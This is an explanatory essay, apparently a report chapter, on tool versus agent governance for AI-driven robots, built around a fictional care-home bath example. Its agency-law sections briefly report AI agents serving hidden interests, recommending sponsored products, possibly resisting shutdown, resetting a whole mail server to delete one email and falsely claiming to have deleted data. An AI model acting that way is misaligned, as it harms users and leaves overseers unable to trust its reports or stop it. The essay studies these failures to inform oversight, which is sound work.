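# Tool governance and agent governance for AI systems with bodies, memory and autonomy

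## How a robot run by a general-purpose model works

Tool governance and agent governance are two approaches to making rules for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act in the world. Tool governance treats a system as a product, with a maker, a stated purpose and checks before sale. Agent governance deals with how a system behaves while it is working, much as an employer supervises staff. Most rules for machines follow the tool approach, which works well enough for a drill or a welding arm that does one job when a person decides it should. The approach is less obviously suited to a robot that takes spoken requests, works out the steps and keeps notes on the person who asked.

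Engineers build these robots around a general-purpose model, an AI model not trained for any single task. The best-known examples are large language models, which were trained on huge amounts of text and can now also handle images and sound. Companies first sold them as chatbots. Developers have since connected them to other software and, more recently, to mechanical arms and legs.

### One request, step by step

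*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) tells a story about a care home in 2036 that begins with a request: “Run me a bath—nice and toasty.” The staff could not keep up, so humanoids (robots shaped roughly like people) now carry coffee, make beds and collect laundry. The home is fictional, but most of the parts its robots would need already exist in some form. The bath request is a useful example of how those parts fit together.

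A microphone picks up the sentence while cameras film the room. The harness is the software between these sensors and the model. It feeds the model information, carries out its requests and stores its notes. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that Google released in July 2026 for directing robots, accepts live video, audio and text as a continuous stream (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The model therefore receives the words along with a view of who spoke and where she is sitting.

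The request alone does not fully specify the task, because "toasty" is not an exact temperature. The harness can add stored notes about the resident, for example that she likes her bath at 38 degrees and has little feeling in her feet. It can also add the home's standing instructions, such as a maximum water temperature.

The model uses all this to write a plan: go to the bathroom, check that the bath is empty, put in the plug, run the taps, test the water, turn the taps off, and tell the resident. In 2022, Google researchers used a system named SayCan to show that language models could break household jobs into steps like these. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, gives the example of a spill. The model worked out that the robot must fetch a rag before going to the spill, and it used its general knowledge to rule out a placemat as a rag. Running a bath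 requires similar everyday knowledge, including that hot water scalds.

To carry out a plan, the model issues a tool call, a request to run a program, a service or a robot skill. The developer gives the model a list of the tools it may use. The model names one and fills in the details, and the harness runs it and returns the result. Hansen and Xu describe developers listing navigation software and movement models as tools, alongside ordinary ones like Google Search. In their demonstration, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot fetches a bag of popcorn on request, with the model calling Spot's own functions for walking and for moving its arm. For the bath, one call would send the robot down the corridor, another would pass on the instruction "put the plug in", and a third might message a nurse.

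The robot then has to notice when it has finished, which Hansen and Xu count among the hardest problems in robotics. Google tests this skill in two ways. In the first test, the model sorts video frames into five bands, from 0–20% done to 80–100% done. ER 2 picks the right band 57.4% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. In the second, the model looks for the exact frame in which something happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 reaches 91.3% accuracy on this test, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. When a robot fills a bath, turning off the tap a second late does no harm, and if it misjudges a half-full bath, it can look again. Water temperature is a more serious problem because an ordinary camera cannot detect it. ER 2 can read liquid thermometers and digital displays, so it would be sensible to put a thermometer in the water.

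Finally, the robot tells the resident that her bath is ready. If she says she would have liked it hotter, the harness can save that preference for next time.

### Two ways to connect the model to the body

The account so far skips over how "put the plug in" becomes a movement of fingers. Engineers have two common answers.

In one design, a reasoning model directs a second model that controls the robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's July release, which uses this design. The reasoning model, ER 2, talks to people, plans and tracks progress over tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The second model, Gemini Robotics 2, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. Asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf,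 a humanoid called Apollo 2 walked to the table, picked up the can, carried it to the bin and put it inside.

Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains the mechanism using RT-2, the first model of this type, which Google announced in July 2023. In one example, RT-2 received a picture from the robot's camera and was asked what the robot should do to move the Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph was on the counter. The model output a string of numbers: three for the position to which the gripper should move, three for its angle, and one for how far to open or close it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the process repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. To teach a language model to produce these numbers, Google had people steer 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 kitchen tasks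 over 17 months. Taylor Swift did not appear in the robot data, but the model had learned about her from the internet and could use that knowledge to direct the arm.

RT-2 was too big to fit on a robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent its commands over the network. That would be a problem in a care home with unreliable wifi, where a resident might be leaning on the robot's arm. Google now offers a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself. According to Parada, it adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed body within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. A successor to the larger action model came out in November 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it can control anything from a table-top arm to a full humanoid, and it keeps the humanoid balanced.

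In the other design, the general-purpose model controls the body without a specialist model. Until recently this hardly worked. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. People who connected it to cheap robot arms found that it could specify exact gripper positions, whereas earlier general-purpose models had given only broad instructions for another model to carry out.

Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, prints the instructions for a similar set-up with a Google model. The job is to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin in it. The harness draws a two-centimetre grid over the picture from the wrist camera, with a crosshair where the fingers will close. The model has a dozen commands, including "grasp", "place" and "move until contact". It writes a sentence describing the picture, sends a command, and checks the next picture. If the grasp fails, its instructions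 are to look again. A rough job takes two to four calls, and a delicate one takes up to twenty.

In another of Rao's examples, a Spot robot has to throw soda cans into a bin with a foot pedal. The model first rehearses by building a simulated copy of the bin and practising standing on three legs. The person who wrote the request also required two separate agents to check the robot before it let go of a can, one checking the foot and the other the hand. A care-home resident who wants a bath will not think to ask for such checks, so somebody has to build them into the harness beforehand.

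Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds at a time between movements when it controls the body directly, and that it is far too large to run on board. A robot would therefore probably still need a small local model for when the connection drops. Control is improving quickly, however. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that a newer version completed 41.2% of attempts at a set of two-armed tasks in November, compared with 19.6% for Astra two months earlier.

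In practice the two designs overlap. In *ATLAS* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to direct a G1 humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree. The model's reasoning ran on a separate computer, while software on the robot handled fast whole-body control. *HITCH* (2026) describes a harness for the same humanoid in which the model makes exactly one call per turn, either a query that measures the scene or a command that moves the body.

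These calls are the useful place to supervise the robot, because software can block a call such as "grasp the plug" before it runs and a person can read it afterwards. The stream of numbers from an action model is much harder to read and includes no reasons.

### How far deployment has got

Few robots in use work this way. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), the industry's trade body, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Rachman and colleagues describe most deployed robots as single-purpose machines that repeatedly spray-paint cars or assemble circuit boards. Outside the factory, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, and 117,000 of those moved goods.

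Humanoids are a small group by comparison, but their number is growing fast. About 2,500 shipped in 2024. More than 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Fortune (2026). Counts for the first half of 2026 disagree: about 19,100 (TechNode, 2026), more than 22,000 (Counterpoint Research, 2026), and nearly 25,000 (IDC, cited in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year (cited in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026), or roughly one new humanoid for every 130 industrial robots already at work.

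Forecasts for the whole of 2026 vary even more. Counterpoint Research expected more than 50,000 machines, which looks likely given that the third quarter alone brought over 16,000. The projection of around 82,000 that Rachman and colleagues cite would require about 44,000 in the last three months if both firms count the same machines, which they may not.

How the humanoids are used matters more here than how many there are. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and training-data production. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, so factories and warehouses received about 4,000 machines. TechNode puts the share for "industrial and commercial applications" above 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figures unless paid performances count as commercial. Shipment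 figures also don't show how the robots are controlled, and Parada writes that most robots still follow a fixed program or a remote human operator.

Reliability is a large part of the reason. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements. They quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in five to ten years. Three years ago, Tan's answer would have been "probably not in my lifetime".

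### Who stands behind the robot

Several parties are involved in the bath. The model developer trains the model. The robot maker builds the body and is often a different company. Google's models, for example, run on machines from Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Either of these firms, or a third, may write the harness. The operator, here the care home, deploys the robot and runs it day to day. It may rent the machine instead of owning it, as Chinese makers already rent out humanoids. The resident is the user.

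A robot's cameras film bystanders who never asked for the robot, such as a visiting daughter or a resident in the next bed. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that a robot's mobility and many sensors make this a bigger privacy problem than a fixed camera or microphone, because the robot can observe people's habits in places where fixed devices do not reach.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and it is not always clear who a robot's principal is. The resident asks for the bath, but the home pays for the robot and sets the temperature limit. If she wants the water at 45 degrees and the home allows at most 40, someone must have decided beforehand whose instruction takes priority.

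Governance is the set of laws, standards, contracts and house rules that determine what a system may do, who must watch it and who is accountable when it causes harm. Oversight is narrower, covering the means by which people know what a system is doing and can correct or stop it. A stop button and a log of tool calls are both means of oversight, while a law that requires the home to keep the log is part of governance.

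Robot developers have begun to build for oversight. Google has a test that measures whether its reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, judges correctly whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Asking for help is useful only if staff are free to answer, which a short-staffed care home cannot guarantee. ER 2 can also halt a humanoid when a person comes near and restart it, without human approval, once the area is clear. This works well on a factory floor but is less useful for a robot whose job is to steady an old woman as she steps into the water.

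The care-home robot is awkward to classify because it has a body, like an industrial arm, and can reason, like a chatbot. Perlo and colleagues place embodied AI, their term for AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world, where classical robots overlap with agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals with some independence. A safety inspector can reasonably see the robot as an appliance, like a hoist, with motors, a measurable grip strength and a manufacturer who can recall it. The manager on duty can reasonably see it as closer to a new care assistant, because it goes into bedrooms, reads residents' notes and interprets their requests. She will want to know whose instructions it follows and who checks its work. If a bath it runs scalds someone, the inspector will look for a faulty sensor, while the manager will have to explain why the robot was running baths unsupervised.

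## What separates a tool from an agent

The inspector and the manager disagree about what sort of thing the robot is, and researchers have the same disagreement. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic AI systems, says that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) calls for a new one.

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same six examples: a thermostat, a route planner on a phone, a driverless taxi, a language model that only writes text, the same model with tools, and the care-home robot.

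### Showing the route or driving it

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. The encyclopaedia of the discussion forum LessWrong credits him with coining the term "tool AI" in that critique. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part. Its main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The software doesn't drive the car, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

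Karnofsky illustrated the difference with two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's probable results and which other actions scored well, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the executing, so Karnofsky thought that even an AI as capable as a human could run as a tool, and would be far safer that way.

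By this definition the route planner is a tool and the taxi is an agent. The thermostat is also an agent, if comparing two temperatures counts as a calculation. A language model that only writes text is a tool, but it becomes an agent if it can make tool calls without a person approving each one. The care home's robot would be a tool, with the same model and motors, if a nurse had to press a button before every step of the bath. This definition should suit regulators because anyone can check whether a person stands between the plan and the action.

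Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that tool AI would be almost as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. One of his objections was that a complicated plan contains more than anyone can read, so the program has to select what to tell the user. If it selects by predicting how the user will react, the report is itself an action directed at the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, so the answer turns out to be correct and the cost is zero.

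Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to mislead, because its instructions don't include maximising anything through its report. This is convincing for Google Maps but less convincing for a chatbot, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and so also optimise the wording of the report.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check what they approve. A chess computer's full explanation for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, and someone who accepts the advice without reading that explanation makes the decision in name only. Plenty of ordinary software acts without offering advice, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture without asking the driver.

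These objections don't sink the definition, but they show how thin the human step can become. Karnofsky's own text allows for this. It suggests that programmers could let a tool gather data with less and less human review as they learn to trust it. (Whether tools tend to turn into agents for this sort of reason is a separate question, for later.)

### Predicting a system by its goals

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has springs or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that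 it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works well on a chess computer. You can predict that it won't take your knight if it can see that it would lose a rook by doing so.

Anything can be described as having beliefs and wants, so such a description is not enough to show that something is an agent. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance yields predictions that nobody could practically get otherwise. Dennett contrasts these with the lectern in a lecture room, which one could describe as believing itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. That description predicts only that the lectern will stay where it is, which everyone already knew.

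Dennett's 1981 essay argues that agency is not just a matter of the observer's ignorance. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. The later essay holds that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. It imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real, because countless different movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares.

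You can just about say that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but an engineer gains nothing by it. Describing the route planner this way is a little more useful. If you know that it "wants" the fastest route and "knows" a bridge is closed, you can guess what it will show. For the robot, this kind of description is almost indispensable. A nurse who hears the bath request and knows the temperature limit can predict where the robot will go and roughly when it will turn off the hot tap, without understanding anything about grippers.

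The intentional stance works just as well on a language model that only writes text, a case where Dennett's test and Karnofsky's give different results. Dennett's test also has no cut-off between tools and agents. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) applies a similar definition to robots and finds that describing a robot by its goals becomes gradually more useful as the robot gets smarter, with no threshold at which it becomes an agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that AI researchers debate how far it makes sense to treat systems as agents, rather than whether they "are" agents. This is reasonable advice for researchers, but a law needs a cut-off to determine which machines it covers.

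### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that an experimenter can run on the system itself. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side the rest of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is therefore:

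- heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Now the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and lets the mouse learn this. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts heading left. To rule out coincidence, the experimenter then makes the mouse land at random whatever it chooses, and moves the cheese again. This time the mouse's choice should not change, because it no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the mouse passes both checks, its choice was a decision and the cheese was the reason for it.

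Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies which agent is deciding and toward what goal, if five assumptions hold. One is that every agent always makes the best available choice, which no real language model does. The proof is therefore more useful for reasoning about agency than for certifying a product.

The thermostat shows how the test works. Suppose it follows one rule: switch the heater on below 20 degrees and off above. When the room is at 18, the heater comes on and the room warms up. Then a technician replaces the heater with a cooling unit and leaves the wiring alone. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches the unit on, and the unit stays on as the room gets colder. By this test the thermostat is not an agent, because its rule did not change when the effect of its action reversed.

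The thermostat together with its designers does count as an agent, however, because the designers would have given it the opposite rule if they had known that the unit would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues extend this to machine learning. A training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) in a different world. Once its developers freeze it, the finished policy generally isn't an agent.

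This test is hard to apply to the taxi, the language model and the robot, because developers usually freeze their policies before release. Suppose a plumber swaps the taps in the care home, so that the red one runs cold. The robot turns on the red tap, reads from the thermometer that the water is too cold, and tries the blue one. It seems to have passed, but it may still be following its old rule, "use whichever tap warms the water", with new information. Whether it passes depends on whether the experimenter treats the thermometer reading as an input to a fixed rule or as information that changes the rule.

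Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition and count this sort of adjustment as adaptation. They require a system to act towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. They grade each ability. The thermostat has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt. An autonomous car models what steering and braking do, and adapts to conditions. A language model adapts to the conversation but has only learned which responses tend to go with which prompts.

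An advanced robotic gripper ranks above a language model that only answers prompts, because the gripper models the effect of its grip and updates its own settings after a failed grasp. This ranking is hard to reconcile with how anyone would supervise the two machines, but the low grade does not apply to a language model that directs a robot.

Swapping the hot and cold taps would still make a good acceptance test. A robot that keeps filling the bath with cold water is following a script. If it finds the other tap instead, it may also find a way around a tap that staff have shut off on purpose, and the care home would want to know that before installing it.

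### Measuring agency by degrees

If no single test gives a clean answer, one option is to give up on a yes or no. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define an agent at all. They name four properties that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal that people give it "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished".
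- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts a long way ahead.

A literature review illustrates the difference between a tool and an agent. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest itself, and the user may never learn which papers it left out.

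Only directness of impact corresponds to Karnofsky's distinction. Chan and colleagues say it is also the property closest to autonomy, which they distinguish from agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, so in this framework they are autonomous but have no agency. The care-home robot is different because nobody has specified how it should run this particular bath.

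*The AI Agent Index* uses the four properties as a working description. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead measures how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) leaves out goal-directedness.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, designed their scales with governance in mind. They score a system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

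- **Autonomy** runs from doing only what the principal dictates to performing every task without oversight. At level 3 the system still needs a person's input for critical decisions. At level 4 it works alone in certain circumstances, and people step in outside them.
- **Efficacy** combines how much the system can change its surroundings with what those surroundings are. A minor effect scores 1 in a simulation, 2 where people must act on the output, and 3 in the physical world. Larger effects score higher in each setting.
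- **Goal complexity** runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into parts, to generating new goals.
- **Generality** runs from being unable to do anything, through a single task such as one board game, to everything that people can do with their minds.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of a Waymo driverless taxi gives it 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is nearly as autonomous as the taxi but can't hurt anyone. It gets 3, 1, 2 and 1 on the same four dimensions.

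Profiles change when developers alter the system around the model. Tools can raise efficacy, and memory can raise goal complexity by letting a system pursue aims that persist over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest reassessing agents for each deployment. A single check before sale would miss later changes. They admit that the efficacy scores are rough. The thermostat scores 3 on their grid, above a chatbot that advises millions of people, simply because it acts on a physical room.

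### Aims set from outside

Some scholars reject the attempt to sort AI systems into tools and agents. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In Rehak's view, AI systems have none of these. People set their "intentions" from outside, and any variation in their output comes from randomness that developers built in. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, similarly argues that when a language model picks the next word at random from a list of likely ones, it makes neither a choice nor a commitment.

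*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues from biology that algorithms "are (and will always remain) tools for real agents". In its account, an organism's most basic goal, to keep itself alive, comes from within, whereas an algorithm's goals come from people, however indirectly. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) applies a less absolute standard, under which an agent must be able to develop new goals while pursuing the ones it was given.

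In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett answered an older version of the argument with a thought experiment. You decide to sleep in a capsule until 2401, and you build a robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps bargain with other robots. Because you are unconscious, it must make its own plans, some of which may last a century and some of which may go against your interests. If the robot's aims are not really its own because you built it to protect you, then people's aims are not really their own either, since natural selection built them to preserve their genes.

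The weak point of the analogy is that natural selection has no intentions to pass on. Dennett acknowledges that no engineer planned ahead, but holds that evolution selects designs for reasons. Someone who thinks purposes need a mind behind them won't accept that, and the dispute has continued for decades.

Evidence can test one part of Rehak's case, the claim that AI systems contain no internal representation of their situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a language model agent moving around grid worlds. It found maps inside the model that roughly encoded where the agent and its goal were. The model's internal states also contained longer-range plans before it reasoned about its move, then narrowed to the next action afterwards. The agent's behaviour stayed consistent when irrelevant features of the grid changed,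 although objects that merely looked like goals could distract it. These results come from a very simple environment and do not show consciousness or responsibility, but they are evidence against Rehak's claim about internal representation.

For governance, the more useful reply is to separate means from ends. Miehling and colleagues claim only that a system can choose how to reach a goal, and leave open whether it can set one. When the resident wanted a bath, the robot chose only to use the tap as a means to that goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) accepts that artefacts get their ends from outside, but points out that they can still develop behaviour their designers did not foresee.

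Rehak also has a practical worry that is harder to dismiss. If people call the robot an agent, the companies that built and deployed it may escape blame. Chan and colleagues share this worry but argue against ruling out AI agency in advance, because people who do so will fail to notice when they are handing over decisions. Accepting AI agency need not excuse anyone, since employers can be liable for harm done by an employee they hired carelessly.

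### The six cases side by side

The last column of the table below gives scores on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, in the order autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The taxi scores are theirs, as are those in the two language-model rows, which are for ChatGPT-3.5 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Because these are different models, the gap between the rows is not all due to the tools. The other scores and the remaining columns apply the published definitions to each case.

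| Case | Carries out its own plan? | Do goals help to predict it? | Adapts if its actions have new effects? | Chan and colleagues' four properties | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No | Direct impact and a simple goal | 1, 3, 1, 1 |
| Route planner | No | Somewhat | Only through new traffic data | All except direct impact | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Within a trip | All four, for driving only | 4, 4, 4, 2 |
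| Language model, text only | No | Yes | Within a conversation | Mainly underspecification | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Same model with tools | Yes, unless a person approves each call | Yes | Within a task | All four | 3, 3, 4, 3 |
| Care-home robot | Yes, unless a person approves each step | Yes | Within a task | All four | 3 or 4, 4, 4, 3 |

Under Rehak's view, none of the six systems in the table would count as an agent. That may be philosophically correct, but a test that classifies the robot and the thermostat the same way can't help a care home decide which of them to supervise.

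The other tests give broadly the same results for the bottom two rows and the taxi. Their results differ for the thermostat, which acts without a person but has almost no judgement, and for the text-only model, which can draft a whole plan but needs somebody else to carry it out. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) draws a line at the same place for a different purpose, between a bare language model and a "language agent", in which software stores beliefs and desires as text and uses the model to plan from them. On that view, the model and its harness should be classified together, so two products with the same model inside can fall on different sides of the line.

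### Four questions behind one word

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "agent" to answer four different questions. In the bath example, the robot carries out the action, since it turns the taps. Whether it pursues a goal is a matter of degree, and the swapped taps would help show how far it does. The goal belongs to the resident, within limits set by the home. These answers don't settle the fourth question, which is who is accountable if the water is too hot.

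Pursuing a goal, acting on it and being liable for the result can occur separately. A route planner pursues a goal without acting on it, while a thermostat acts with hardly any goal. A human employee does both, often for someone else's ends, and the employer may still have to pay for damage the employee causes.

Ordinary people seem to separate accountability from agency easily. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents mostly held developers, rather than the robots, morally responsible for what fictional AI robots did. They also cite an experiment on emergencies in which people followed robots into further danger, apparently because they assumed that capable and responsible people had designed the robots. Residents who trust a robot for that reason are relying on a company they don't know to have designed it well.

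The best starting point for writing rules is who carries out the action, because a person who stands between a plan and its execution can stop it. On this approach, a tool informs or extends a person's action while the person decides what is done. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human involvement. A welding arm that repeats movements an engineer chose is still a tool, because it doesn't choose its own actions. Neither definition implies anything about consciousness or legal status.

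"Tool" and "agent" both describe an arrangement between a machine and the people around it, and that arrangement can change during a shift. The care-home robot is a tool at ten in the morning, when a nurse approves each step of the bath, and an agent at three the next morning, when the approvals are switched off and one person is on duty for the whole building.

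## Tool governance, agent governance and who answers for harm

While a nurse approves every step, the care home's main concern is whether the robot is sound, which is a matter of tool governance. Once it works alone at night without those approvals, the home also has to know what the robot may do unasked, who is watching it and how they can stop it. Agent governance covers these questions about the robot's conduct.

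| | Tool governance | Agent governance |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules address | The product: its design, construction and instructions | What the system does at work, and who supervises it |
| When checks happen | Mainly before sale | Before it starts a job, and for as long as it works |
| Standard | Is the product defective? | Was the conduct reasonable, and within the system's authority? |
| Records | Design files, test results, batch numbers | Instructions, tool calls, approvals and interventions |
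| Remedy | Recall or repair of every affected unit | Narrower permissions, suspension or withdrawal of authority |

Most workplaces combine tool governance and agent governance. A building site needs both a crane that meets the design rules and a driver who has passed a test. The conduct rules could focus on people because a person was always at the controls.

When a robot runs a bath too hot, an investigator who suspects a faulty thermometer needs the maker's test results. If the thermometer was fine, she needs a log of the request, the notes that the harness added, each tool call and any approval. A maker can comply with every product rule and still have no such log.

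A recall covers every unit with the same fault, while a suspension normally affects one worker. But thousands of robots can run identical copies of a model. If one of them scalds someone by misreading a request, the others would probably misread it too, so suspending only that robot would make little sense. Agent governance for AI therefore needs something like a recall as well.

Rules can govern the conduct of something that isn't a legal person (an entity that can own property, owe debts and appear in court in its own name). A guard dog, unlike an employee or a driver, isn't a legal person, yet Britain's Guard Dogs Act 1975 forbids anyone to use one unless a capable handler is present and in control of it, or the dog is secured. All the duties under the Act fall on people.

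### Hidden information, discretion and loyalty

Legal scholars have begun to ask how much of the law about human agents applies to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines this question in detail, combining the economics of delegation with the common law of agency, the judge-made rules on one person acting for another. It finds that AI agents raise several problems that employers and clients have always had with the people who act for them.

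One problem is hidden information. A job candidate knows more than the employer about their own abilities and, once hired, about how well the work went. A care home that buys a robot is in the employer's position. The law requires a human agent to tell the principal what the principal would want to know. That duty is hard to extend to a model because researchers cannot reliably establish what a model "knows".

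Discretion is another issue. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without specifying the platform, the products or the sales tactics. "Nice and toasty" leaves similar gaps on a smaller scale. Under the common law, a human agent is expected to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to go back and ask.

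The remaining problem is whether agents are loyal to their users. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The more immediate worry is that the companies that build agents may have them serve company interests. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A care robot could likewise recommend sponsored bath oil or incontinence pads, and few residents would notice.

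Employers deal with these problems through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that any of the three will work well on AI agents:

- **Incentives:** A bonus means nothing to software that doesn't want money. Programming an AI system to value its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Many AI failures also come from a lack of competence, which no bonus cures.
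- **Monitoring:** AI agents can work too fast, and in too many places, for people to follow. Close human checking also removes much of the reason for delegating. Other AI systems could do the watching, but they may fail in the same ways.
- **Enforcement:** Fines and prison don't frighten a model. A principal can still withdraw its authority, but stopping a system that people depend on may be costly, and some systems may resist.

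The point about monitoring is more convincing for software agents than for robots. A bath takes several minutes to fill, so a person watching a robot fill it has time to turn off the tap. In a care home, the difficulty is more likely to be that one night worker has to watch twenty robots. The point about enforcement applies fully to robots, because a home that relies on them at night can't switch them all off without leaving residents unattended.

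These objections apply to managing a model as if it were an employee, not to agent governance in general. Kolt's proposals include identifiers for AI agents, real-time monitoring, activity logs, and liability for the people and companies best placed to prevent harm or pay for it.

### Why an AI system makes a poor legal agent

Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problem but doesn't propose applying it directly, and under US law it probably wouldn't apply. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary published by the American Law Institute in 2006, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It qualifies this with the words "at present", and some scholars think the case for applying agency law is stronger the more autonomous the system is.

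Cheong and colleagues argue that the relationship between principal and agent in agency law doesn't fit AI agents. Agency law assumes a principal who instructs an agent, but the model developer, the company that hosts the model, the writer of the harness and the user all shape what an AI agent does, and the user can't see most of the others' influence. The number of parties alone doesn't defeat the comparison, because human agents such as trustees and lawyers sometimes serve several principals too. But a model developer forms the system's judgement through training, whereas a lawyer's clients can only give the lawyer instructions.

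Cheong and colleagues also doubt that AI agents can meet an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite one that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had only removed them from a memory file and still had them in its current session. Such failures may become rarer as models improve. But agency law disciplines people through their money, reputation and freedom, and even an improved AI system will have none of these to lose.

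Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that agency law shouldn't apply directly, but they think engineers can learn from it. Centuries of disputes have produced a good list of what goes wrong when one person acts for another, and engineers can design systems to prevent those problems. Much of their solution relies on application programming interfaces, the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. For example, an employee can run a bath above 40 degrees even if a manager has forbidden it, but a robot can't do so with the tap if the tap controller accepts no command for hotter water. The robot might still be able to heat the water another way.

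### A scalded resident

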